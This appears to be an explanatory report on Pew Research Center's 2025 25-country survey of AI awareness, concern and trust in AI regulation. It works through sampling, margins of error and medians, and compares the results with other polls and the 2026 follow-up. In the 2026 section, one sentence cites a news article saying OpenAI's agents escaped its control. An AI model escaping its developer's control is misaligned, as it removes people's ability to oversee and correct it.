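# Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of attitudes toward AI in 25 countries

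## How the survey was carried out and how to read its figures

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries about artificial intelligence (AI). It asked how much they had heard about AI, whether its growing use in daily life made them concerned or excited, and whether they trusted their own country, the European Union (EU), the US and China to regulate it effectively. The results appeared on 15 October 2025 in *How People Around the World View AI*, by Jacob Poushter, Moira Fagan and Manolo Corichi. Broadly, people were more concerned than excited, and they trusted their own country and the EU more than the US or China.

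Pew describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy. Its parent and main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US non-profit. The AI questions were part of the spring 2025 round of Pew's international polling, the Global Attitudes Survey. The Pew Charitable Trusts lists American foreign policy, globalisation, terrorism and democracy among the subjects of such surveys. Only questions 30 to 32 of the questionnaire were about AI, so most people outside the US had probably already answered a series of questions on other subjects. This may have affected their answers, especially those about foreign powers.

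Ten of the 25 countries are in Europe: France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The others are Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea in the Asia-Pacific region; Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in Latin America; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in sub-Saharan Africa; Israel and Turkey in the Middle East and North Africa; and Canada and the United States in North America. Pew did not survey China, which has roughly a sixth of the world's population, although the report includes a good deal of opinion from other countries about China as a regulator of AI.

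### The interviews

Outside the US, polling firms working for Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025. They interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries (the ten European countries, Canada, Japan and South Korea) and face to face in ten (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey). In Australia they surveyed members of a standing panel of randomly recruited people, nearly all of whom answered online.

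Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) describes how people were sampled in each country. For the telephone surveys, the polling firms dialled random numbers. Most were mobile numbers, and in Hungary, Poland and South Korea all of them were. For the face-to-face surveys, the firms drew a random set of localities, then households within them, and in most countries used a computer to pick one adult from each household. The samples excluded the Nigerian states of Adamawa, Borno and Yobe because of the security situation. They also excluded Manipur, Nagaland and several other areas in India, and districts in Turkey that the 2023 earthquake had damaged.

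Interviews in Indonesia began on 8 January, twelve days before Donald Trump returned to the US presidency, and ended in February, while those in Italy ran until 26 April. This difference in timing matters a little when comparing the two countries' trust in the US.

For the US, Pew used its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. In the first wave, from 24 to 30 March 2025, 3,605 members answered the questions about trust. In the second, from 9 to 15 June, 5,023 answered the ones about awareness and feelings. Neither wave asked both sets of questions, so analysts cannot use the US data to test whether people who are excited about AI also trust their country more to regulate it. Pew says it cannot compare the two samples directly, so it leaves the US out of some analyses. It still includes the US in the national rankings and medians.

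The methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* gives response rates of 89% and 88% for the two US waves, and then a cumulative rate of 3%. The second figure counts everyone who dropped out along the way. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) shows the arithmetic for a later wave of the same panel, in March 2026:

- 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey.
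- 74% of those whom Pew then invited agreed to join the panel.
- 40% of those who agreed were still active when the wave began.
- 87% of the active members whom Pew sampled completed it.

Multiplying the four shares gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits. Weighting corrects for nonresponse only to the extent that the 97% who didn't take part think like participants with the same traits.

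### The questions, and the people who did not answer them

Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), called the "topline" from here on, gives the exact question wordings and the percentages for each country. It has three types of question. For the awareness question, Pew described AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked whether people had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it. For the feelings question, Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. For the trust question, Pew asked how much trust people had in each of four powers to regulate the use of AI effectively, and offered the choices a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure.

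The trust and feelings figures are not directly comparable, because interviewers offered "not sure" as an answer only on trust. On feelings, anyone without a view had to volunteer that or refuse to answer. In Japan, only 1% of adults gave no answer on their feelings about AI, but 27% were not sure about the US as a regulator and 37% were not sure about the EU. Part of the difference must come from the subject, since most people know their own feelings better than they know the EU. Even so, the same level of trust can mean different things in different countries. In both Japan and the US, 43% of adults trusted the EU, but 21% distrusted it in Japan, compared with 40% in the US.

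On the question about feelings toward AI, missing answers were concentrated in a few countries. In India, 26% of adults gave no answer, compared with 20% in Nigeria and Turkey and 16% in Israel. The share was no higher than 6% in any country Pew surveyed by telephone. Pew includes people who didn't answer when it calculates percentages, which lowers the figure for every answer. The topline figure for Indians who are more concerned than excited is 19%, one of the lowest in the survey. Among Indians who answered, the share is about 26%, which is still low but much closer to the 29% in Germany, where almost everybody answered. Nobody knows how the Indians who didn't answer would have split. Pew also warns in several of its breakdowns that older or less educated people were less likely to respond, so the gaps between those groups and others are uncertain for the same reason.

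People can also answer with little or no knowledge of AI. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing at all about it, yet only 10% gave no answer when asked how its spread made them feel. At least 39% of the Kenyan sample therefore said how they felt about something they had not heard of before the survey.

The way Pew reached people may also affect the figures. People often give more agreeable answers to an interviewer in person than on a screen, with telephone answers somewhere in between. Pew surveyed Hungary and Poland both by telephone and face to face in 2024, so *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump* compares that year's telephone results with the telephone results from 2025. This kind of correction isn't possible for comparisons between countries. The countries surveyed by telephone are all high-income under the World Bank's classification, and those surveyed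 face to face are all middle-income except Israel. If people in Kenya or Indonesia seem more trusting than people in France, the survey alone cannot separate the effect of living there from the effect of having an interviewer in the room.

### Margins of error

The table gives each country's interview method, sample size, margin of error and share of missing answers on feelings. Of the 24 samples outside the US, 21 have between 998 and 1,053 people.

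| Country | Interview | People | Margin of error (± points) | No answer on feelings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Telephone | 1,024 | 3.6 | 1 |
| US, March (trust) | Panel | 3,605 | 1.9 | – |
| US, June (awareness, feelings) | Panel | 5,023 | 1.6 | 1 |
| France | Telephone | 1,006 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Germany | Telephone | 1,006 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Greece | Telephone | 1,010 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Hungary | Telephone | 1,020 | 3.7 | 2 |
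| Italy | Telephone | 1,007 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Netherlands | Telephone | 1,000 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Poland | Telephone | 1,002 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Spain | Telephone | 1,001 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Sweden | Telephone | 1,001 | 3.8 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Telephone | 1,006 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Australia | Panel | 1,829 | 2.5 | 0 |
| India | Face to face | 3,545 | 2.9 | 26 |
| Indonesia | Face to face | 1,022 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Japan | Telephone | 1,006 | 3.7 | 1 |
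| South Korea | Telephone | 1,042 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Israel | Face to face | 998 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Turkey | Face to face | 1,048 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Kenya | Face to face | 1,049 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 1,037 | 4.2 | 20 |
| South Africa | Face to face | 1,570 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Argentina | Face to face | 1,001 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Brazil | Face to face | 1,053 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Mexico | Face to face | 1,050 | 4.4 | 6 |

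A margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Pew states it at 95% confidence: if it drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The Netherlands, with exactly 1,000 people, makes a convenient example. For a simple random sample and a share of 50%, where the margin is widest, the formula is

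1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

Pew's samples give less precise estimates than simple random samples of the same size, because weighting makes some people count for more than others and face-to-face interviewers work through clusters of neighbours, who tend to resemble each other. The design effect measures this loss of precision. Multiplying the margin of error for a simple random sample by the square root of the design effect gives the actual margin. The Dutch design effect is 1.58, so the margin is 3.1 × √1.58, or the 3.9 points in the table.

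The margin is somewhat smaller for shares further from 50%. In the Netherlands, 34% were more concerned than excited, and putting 0.34 × 0.66 in the formula gives a margin of 3.7 points. The true share is probably between about 30% and 38%. The one-point difference between the Netherlands (34%) and Hungary (33%) is therefore too small to show that the Dutch worry more.

A large design effect makes a sample less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. India has three and a half times as many respondents as the Netherlands, partly because Pew interviewed extra people in majority-Muslim areas and then weighted them back down. With a design effect of 3.20, the Indian sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100. Kenya's is about as precise as one of 430. Margins of error are wider still for subgroups, such as adults under 35 in one country. These margins cover only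 sampling error, not errors caused by awkward wording, missing answers or the presence of an interviewer.

### Medians

Most of the headline numbers are 25-country medians. To get one, Pew ranks the 25 national percentages and takes the middle one, the 13th. The topline has these figures for the share with a lot of or some trust in the US to regulate AI, from highest to lowest:

The median of the 25 countries' figures is the 13th when they are ranked from highest to lowest. In the following list, it is 37: 79, 70, 64, 62, 58, 56, 54, 50, 44, 41, 37, 37, **37**, 35, 35, 35, 34, 33, 33, 32, 30, 25, 24, 23, 21.

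The median is the 13th of the 25 countries' figures, 37%, which Greece, Poland and the United Kingdom share. It would be the same if Nigeria's figure, the highest at 79%, were 60%. The average is higher than the median, at 42%, because the trusting countries are further above the median than the distrustful ones are below it.

Pew calculates a median separately for each answer, so the medians for one question need not add to 100%. On feelings about AI, the medians are 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited, which add to 92%. Including the 3% median for people who gave no answer raises the total only to 95%. The total falls short because the middle country changes from answer to answer. The 34% is the Netherlands' figure, but 48% of the Dutch were equally concerned and excited; the 42% is the figure for Poland and South Africa. None of the 25 countries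 has all three medians as its actual result.

A median is the figure for the middle country on the list, so it depends on which countries are included. It doesn't measure opinion across the world's population, or even across the combined population of the 25 countries. Each country counts once, so Hungary, with fewer than ten million people, has the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting the trust figures by population would put trust in the US at roughly half rather than 37%, mostly because about two in five people in these countries live in India, where 64% trusted the US.

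### The 2026 survey

This dependence becomes a practical problem when there is a second survey. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026), published on 17 September 2026, covers 37 countries where Pew surveyed adults between February and June. Pew again used a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, and again surveyed its own panel in the US, this time from 22 to 28 June.

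The 2026 methodology lists all 25 countries from the 2025 survey, the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and eleven more countries: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. All the new countries except Chile and Singapore are middle-income, and in 2025 people in poorer countries had generally heard less about AI. Adding middle-income countries can therefore shift a median even if no one has changed their mind.

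As an extreme example, suppose twelve countries were added to the 25 surveyed on trust in the US, each with a share above 54%. The middle country would be the 19th of 37, and the median would rise from 37% to 54% even though none of the original figures had changed. The difference between a 25-country median and a 37-country median therefore can't be read as a trend. An analyst who wants a trend across countries can recalculate both medians using only the 25 countries that appear in both years.

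Comparisons over time are more reliable within a single country, provided that Pew kept the question and the interview method the same. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier on the same panel. The 2025 figure has a margin of error of 1.6 points and the 2026 figure has its own margin, so the two-point rise may be due to chance.

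## What people had heard about AI, and whether it concerned or excited them

By the spring of 2025, most people in the 25 countries had heard of AI. Far more people were mainly concerned about its spread than mainly excited, but in most countries the largest group felt both equally.

### Awareness

Pew's description of AI, which gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, is rather dated. It fits voice typing and photo apps better than chatbots, which it doesn't mention, so people may have had different things in mind when they said how much they had heard about AI. They also decided for themselves what counted as "a lot".

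Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing at all. The share who had heard a lot was highest in Japan (53%), France (52%) and Germany (51%), and lowest in India (14%) and Kenya (12%). India and Kenya were also the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard at least a little.

People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between gross domestic product (GDP) per capita and the share of people who had heard a lot. A correlation of 1 would mean the countries lay exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean there was no linear pattern. In the US, where GDP per capita is about $86,000, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya, where it is about $2,200. South Korea fits the pattern badly. It is richer than Hungary, but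 only 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot, compared with 38% of Hungarians.

Age explains part of the South Korean figure, because 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 6% of those aged 50 and over. Younger adults were more aware in every country except South Africa, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Greece (68% against 20%) and narrowest in Kenya (14% against 7%).

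In about half the countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI, with a particularly large gap in Hungary (49% against 27%). More educated people had usually heard more too, and people who are online almost constantly had heard more in every country. In Poland, 68% of them had heard a lot, compared with 26% of everyone else. These groups overlap, since young people also tend to spend more time online. Pew compares one trait at a time, so its figures don't show how much age matters among people with the same schooling and internet habits.

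### Concern and excitement

The table shows how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It ranks the countries by the share who were mainly concerned, meaning more concerned than excited.

| Country | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | Mainly excited (%) | Had heard a lot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 45 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 44 |
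| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 22 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 34 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 41 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 24 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 30 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 34 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 52 |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 46 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 38 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 18 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 46 |
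| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 12 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 51 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 53 |
| Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 19 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 36 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 14 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 21 |
| **Median** | **34** | **42** | **16** | **34** |

People who were mainly excited outnumbered those who were mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea. In India and Nigeria the two groups were about the same size, given the margins of error. South Korea had the smallest share of mainly concerned people mostly because 61% chose the middle answer, so low concern doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm.

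In most countries, older adults were more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned (18 countries according to the report's text, 19 according to its chart). In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the US the gap was only seven points, because 47% of Americans under 35 were mainly concerned too. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

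In some countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI, as in the United Kingdom (47% against 32%). In about half of the countries, people with less education were more likely to be concerned than people with more. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

### Where the middle answer really leads

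The table shows "equally concerned and excited" as the most common answer in 18 countries, but Pew's report gives the number as 15. The report doesn't explain the difference, but Pew probably left out countries where the lead was too small to be statistically significant.

Testing a lead takes a different formula from the one for a single percentage. A person who picks one answer can't pick the other, so a sample with too many people in one group will tend to have too few in the other, and the gap between them varies more than either share does. If *M* is the country's published margin of error, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the margin of error for the lead is

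2 × *M* × √(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²).

In Poland, 42% chose the middle answer and 37% were mainly concerned. That five-point lead is within its margin of error of 6.9 points, calculated from the published margin of 3.9 points as 2 × 3.9 × √(0.42 + 0.37 − 0.05²). The middle answer's leads in two other countries are also within the margin of error. In Argentina it leads "mainly concerned" by two points (41% to 39%), with a margin of 7.3, and in Israel it leads "mainly excited" by five points (34% to 29%), with a margin of 6.3.

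Removing these three countries from the 18 leaves 15, but this is only a reconstruction, and the United Kingdom complicates it. The lead there is seven points and the margin is 7.5, so on the rounded figures it fails as well. The unrounded lead in the sample could be almost eight points, which would pass. Israel's lead would just count if its sample were treated as a simple random one, because the margin would shrink to 4.9 points.

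By the same test, "mainly concerned" was clearly the most common answer in the US, Italy, Australia and Brazil, and narrowly the most common in Greece. In Canada and Spain, the gap was too small to say which answer led. The headline is right that more people are concerned than excited, but in most of the countries mixed feelings were at least as common as concern.

### Does hearing more about AI make people more worried?

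In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it than those who had heard a little. In South Korea, the shares were 39% and 19%.

Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to have more people who are mainly concerned about it, but the relationship is weak. The topline of Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives both shares for all 25 countries, and the correlation between them is 0.36. Differences in awareness therefore account for about 13% of the variation in concern, and with only 25 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Missing answers also inflate the correlation, because they lower the share counted as concerned in India, Nigeria and Turkey, where awareness is also low. Among people who answered the question about their feelings, the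 correlation falls to about 0.23.

People who have heard a lot about AI can be less worried than others in their own country, even if countries where more people have heard a lot are more worried overall. This can happen because countries differ in how worried people are at every level of awareness. Suppose half of adults in country A have heard a lot, and 30% of them are mainly concerned, compared with 50% of everyone else. The national figure is then 40%. In country B, only a fifth have heard a lot, and the shares are 15% and 30%, so the national figure is 27%.

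The survey does not show that hearing about AI changes how people feel about it. Within a country, young people who are always online hear more about AI and are also more excited about it, and people who already like AI may seek out news about it. People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI, but those countries also differ from poorer ones in their jobs, news coverage and, in this survey, interview methods.

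Attitudes toward AI also vary much more within countries than between them. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutions. In response to questions about specific uses of AI, roughly six in ten adults said they worried that it would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing a medical operation. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes.

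### Polls that asked differently

In September 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of 37 countries, carried out with Microsoft, that seems to contradict Pew's. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism outweighed concern. People with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all except the US, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

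The two surveys cover different countries. About half of Pew's 25 are in Europe or are English-speaking countries elsewhere, and Gallup also found the most worry in Western countries. In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell listed the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as near the top for worry, and had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

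But the choice of countries can't fully explain the difference. If Canada is among Gallup's 37 countries, as that ranking suggests, positive feelings were more common than negative ones there, yet Pew's 2025 survey found 45% of Canadians mainly concerned and only 9% mainly excited. The date can't explain much either, because Pew's 2026 survey found more people excited than concerned in only a handful of countries.

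The difference between the questions probably matters more. Gallup compares positive emotions with negative ones, while Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and lets them say they feel both equally. A Canadian who is both hopeful and worried about AI would probably choose that middle answer, but might count as positive in Gallup's survey.

US polls show how much offering a middle answer can matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys from 2026. Pew offered a middle answer and found 52% mainly concerned, 37% in the middle and 9% mainly excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative shares are nearly the same, but the positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll. The questions also differ in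 other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the middle answer. Still, it suggests that many people in Pew's middle group lean positive when they have to choose. If that is also true in countries where half of adults chose the middle answer, it could explain much of the gap between Pew and Gallup.

The polling company Ipsos's *AI Monitor* (2026) asks about nervousness and excitement separately instead of in a single forced-choice question. Many people report both, which is consistent with the large group in Pew's survey who were equally concerned and excited. The percentages are harder to compare because Ipsos interviews mostly online and so tends to miss people with little internet access, who are less enthusiastic about AI in Pew's data.

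In the US, all five of the surveys that Roser compared found more negative views of AI than positive ones, as did Gallup's international survey, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In other countries, whether the public appears optimistic or worried can depend on the question asked.

Gallup, like Pew, has trouble identifying causes. People who use AI often trust it more and worry less, but Diego-Rosell told Gault that the data can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. He also suggested that the negative feelings in the three exceptional countries might partly reflect general stress in people's lives.

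### Changes up to 2026

Pew has asked Americans about their feelings toward AI six times. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

| Survey | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | Mainly excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
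| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Pew also changed the question's wording after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included the definition in the question. The new wording can't explain the jump, because it gave almost the same result in December 2022 as the old wording did in 2021.

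Concern about AI has changed little among Americans overall since 2023, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that it has kept rising among young adults. By 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

The 2026 survey allows some direct comparisons for other countries. Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert describe growing awareness, and growing concern "in some places". The 2026 figures in the next table come from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of Pew's results by the Russian news agency АПН.

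| Answer | Country | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot | Hungary | 38 | 49 |
| Had heard a lot | Canada | 41 | 47 |
| Had heard a lot | US | 47 | 48 |
| Mainly concerned | Australia | 49 | 53 |
| Mainly concerned | Brazil | 48 | 52 |
| Mainly concerned | Canada | 45 | 50 |
| Mainly concerned | US | 50 | 52 |
| Mainly excited | Israel | 29 | 29 |
| Mainly excited | Nigeria | 20 | 25 |
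| Mainly excited | South Korea | 22 | 21 |

The growth in awareness is the firmer finding. In 2025, Japan, France and Germany were the only surveyed countries where more than half of adults had heard a lot about AI. In 2026, this was also true in Australia, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The UK share rose by at least nine percentage points.

The changes in concern are smaller. If the 2026 samples were about as precise as those of 2025, Australia's rise is just large enough to be statistically significant, Canada's is borderline, and those in Brazil and the US could be due to chance. In Nigeria, people who were mainly excited had come to slightly outnumber those who were mainly concerned. According to АПН, the increase in concern over recent years has come from younger people, most noticeably in Australia, Brazil, Japan, Poland and Sweden. This would narrow the age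 gaps that Pew found in 2025.

Outside the US, interviewing ended in mid-May. Horváth (2026), in the Hungarian news article *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, points out that this was before people learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, so concern may have risen since.

The 2026 survey also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, which the 25-country survey had not asked. In Australia and South Korea, 76% expected fewer. The share was 71% in the US, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and the United Kingdom, and 60% in France. In Hungary, 50% expected fewer jobs and 6% more, while over a quarter were unsure. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth than job losses, by 27% to 26%. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect losses than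 those in middle-income ones. In 2024, 64% of Americans had expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years; there is no earlier figure for the other countries.

People can evidently expect serious economic harm from AI without describing themselves as more concerned than excited, so their feelings about AI are not a reliable guide to their predictions. South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly concerned in 2025, and in 2026 the excited still outnumbered the concerned there. Yet they were tied as the most likely to expect job losses, and 54% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any of the 37 countries.

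## Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

Many people who worry about AI still trust their own country to regulate it. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% had little or none.

### What the question asked

Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Here, "trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not too much" and "none at all". People could also say they were not sure.

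In Canada, for example, Pew asked people about their trust in Canada to regulate AI effectively. The question didn't mention the Canadian government, a ministry or a law, so people could have been thinking of the prime minister, the courts or Canadians in general. Some may have taken "effectively" to mean strictly, others competently, and others without harming economic growth. Someone who wants tough rules and someone who wants hardly any could both say they trust their country, each expecting it to regulate the way they prefer. The results therefore don't measure support for a country's AI laws.

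### Results by country

The table gives the national figures from Pew Research Center's topline.

| Country | Trust (%) | Of which a lot (%) | Distrust (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 71 | 4 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 28 | 16 | 10 |
| Israel | 72 | 39 | 19 | 7 |
| Germany | 70 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Australia | 65 | 14 | 32 | 3 |
| Canada | 64 | 18 | 23 | 13 |
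| South Africa | 64 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Turkey | 60 | 29 | 27 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 12 | 30 | 13 |
| Hungary | 56 | 14 | 33 | 10 |
| South Korea | 55 | 11 | 29 | 15 |
| Spain | 55 | 19 | 35 | 10 |
| Sweden | 55 | 11 | 29 | 16 |
| Kenya | 54 | 17 | 28 | 18 |
| Poland | 53 | 9 | 34 | 12 |
| Mexico | 50 | 19 | 37 | 12 |
| France | 47 | 17 | 45 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 17 | 37 | 15 |
| US | 44 | 8 | 47 | 9 |
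| Japan | 41 | 7 | 39 | 21 |
| Italy | 37 | 16 | 48 | 15 |
| Brazil | 36 | 16 | 45 | 19 |
| Argentina | 33 | 13 | 43 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 4 | 73 | 5 |
| **Median** | **55** | **17** | **32** | **12** |

Most people who trust their own country to regulate AI trust it only mildly. India was the only country where more than four in ten adults had a lot of trust, and in the US and Japan fewer than one in ten did. Distrust was more common than trust in Greece, Italy, Argentina, Brazil and the US, although the three-point gap in the US is small enough to be due to chance. In Greece, a third of adults had no trust at all.

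Countries where more adults were mainly concerned about AI tended to have fewer who trusted their country to regulate it (the correlation between the two shares was −0.51). Australia and Canada were clear exceptions. Both were among the most worried countries in the survey, yet nearly two-thirds of adults in each trusted their country to regulate AI.

### Who trusts their country more

Poushter and colleagues could compare people's feelings about AI with their trust in their own country to regulate it in 24 countries, all except the US. In 19 of them, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country than people who were mainly concerned, and those who were equally excited and concerned fell in between. The differences in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey were not statistically significant.

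The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Only about 100 people in the Greek sample were mainly excited, so this 35-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The narrowest of the 19 gaps was 12 points, in Indonesia (81% against 69%).

The link between excitement about AI and trust in one's own country to regulate it could run in either direction. People who expect their country to control AI have less reason to fear it, and people who like AI may assume that regulating it will be easy. Some people may also be more trusting than others, which would explain why, in many countries, those who were excited about AI also had more trust in the US and China.

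In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party or parties were more likely than everyone else to trust their country to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues give the size of the gap only for the US, where 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

Pew counted people as government supporters if the party they identified with was in power at the time of the survey, either alone or in a coalition. Everyone else counted as a nonsupporter, including people who named no party or refused to answer. Because nonsupporters include people without a party as well as opposition supporters, the comparison may understate the gap between government and opposition supporters.

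Pew coded parties as governing based on who held power at the time of the survey and didn't update the coding for later elections. In South Korea, the governing party in the data is the People Power Party, which lost the presidency in June 2025, four months before the report came out. This coding makes sense for studying what was associated with trust in spring 2025, but the data don't show how the same South Koreans would have answered under the new president.

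### Are people judging AI policy or their government?

These patterns suggest that people may be expressing general political trust more than a judgment of how their country handles AI.

The argument begins with the claim that most people probably know little about AI regulation. In the median country, only about a third of adults had heard a lot about AI, and presumably fewer have followed the laws on it. The claim is plausible, but Pew didn't ask whether people knew of any AI rules in their country.

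The argument next assumes that people without specific knowledge answer survey questions based on how they feel about their country or its leaders. Pew's data can't test this directly, but they can show whether the answers are consistent with it.

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI may depend on who is in power. The best evidence comes from the US, where Pew asked its panel in 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

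However, AI policy also changed with the president. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Democrats may have lost confidence because they disliked the revocation, and Republicans may have gained confidence because they prefer lighter rules.

Other US surveys make that explanation less convincing, because supporters of the two parties don't differ much over how far regulation should go. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes a 2025 survey that asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answered "not far enough". In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If party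 supporters want similar levels of regulation but differ by 18 points in trust, much of that difference probably comes from how they see the people in charge.

The argument also implies that trust should vary between countries with similar rules. The EU's AI Act applies in all nine member states that Pew surveyed, but trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 70% in Germany. The law can't explain a gap that large, but national authorities do much of the enforcement, and Greeks may reasonably doubt that theirs will do it well. That doubt would be a judgment about AI regulation, even if it came from experience of the Greek state in other areas.

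People who are more excited about AI also tend to trust their country more to regulate it. This suggests that their trust doesn't depend only on their views about politics, though optimistic people may be more positive about both politics and AI.

Political loyalty affects this trust, but the published results don't show how much. To find out, researchers could ask the same people how far they trust their country to regulate food, medicines and AI. If the three answers were nearly always the same, the one about AI would add little to the other two. Researchers could also describe an actual AI law to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and see whether their trust differed from that of the other half.

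### India: trust without awareness

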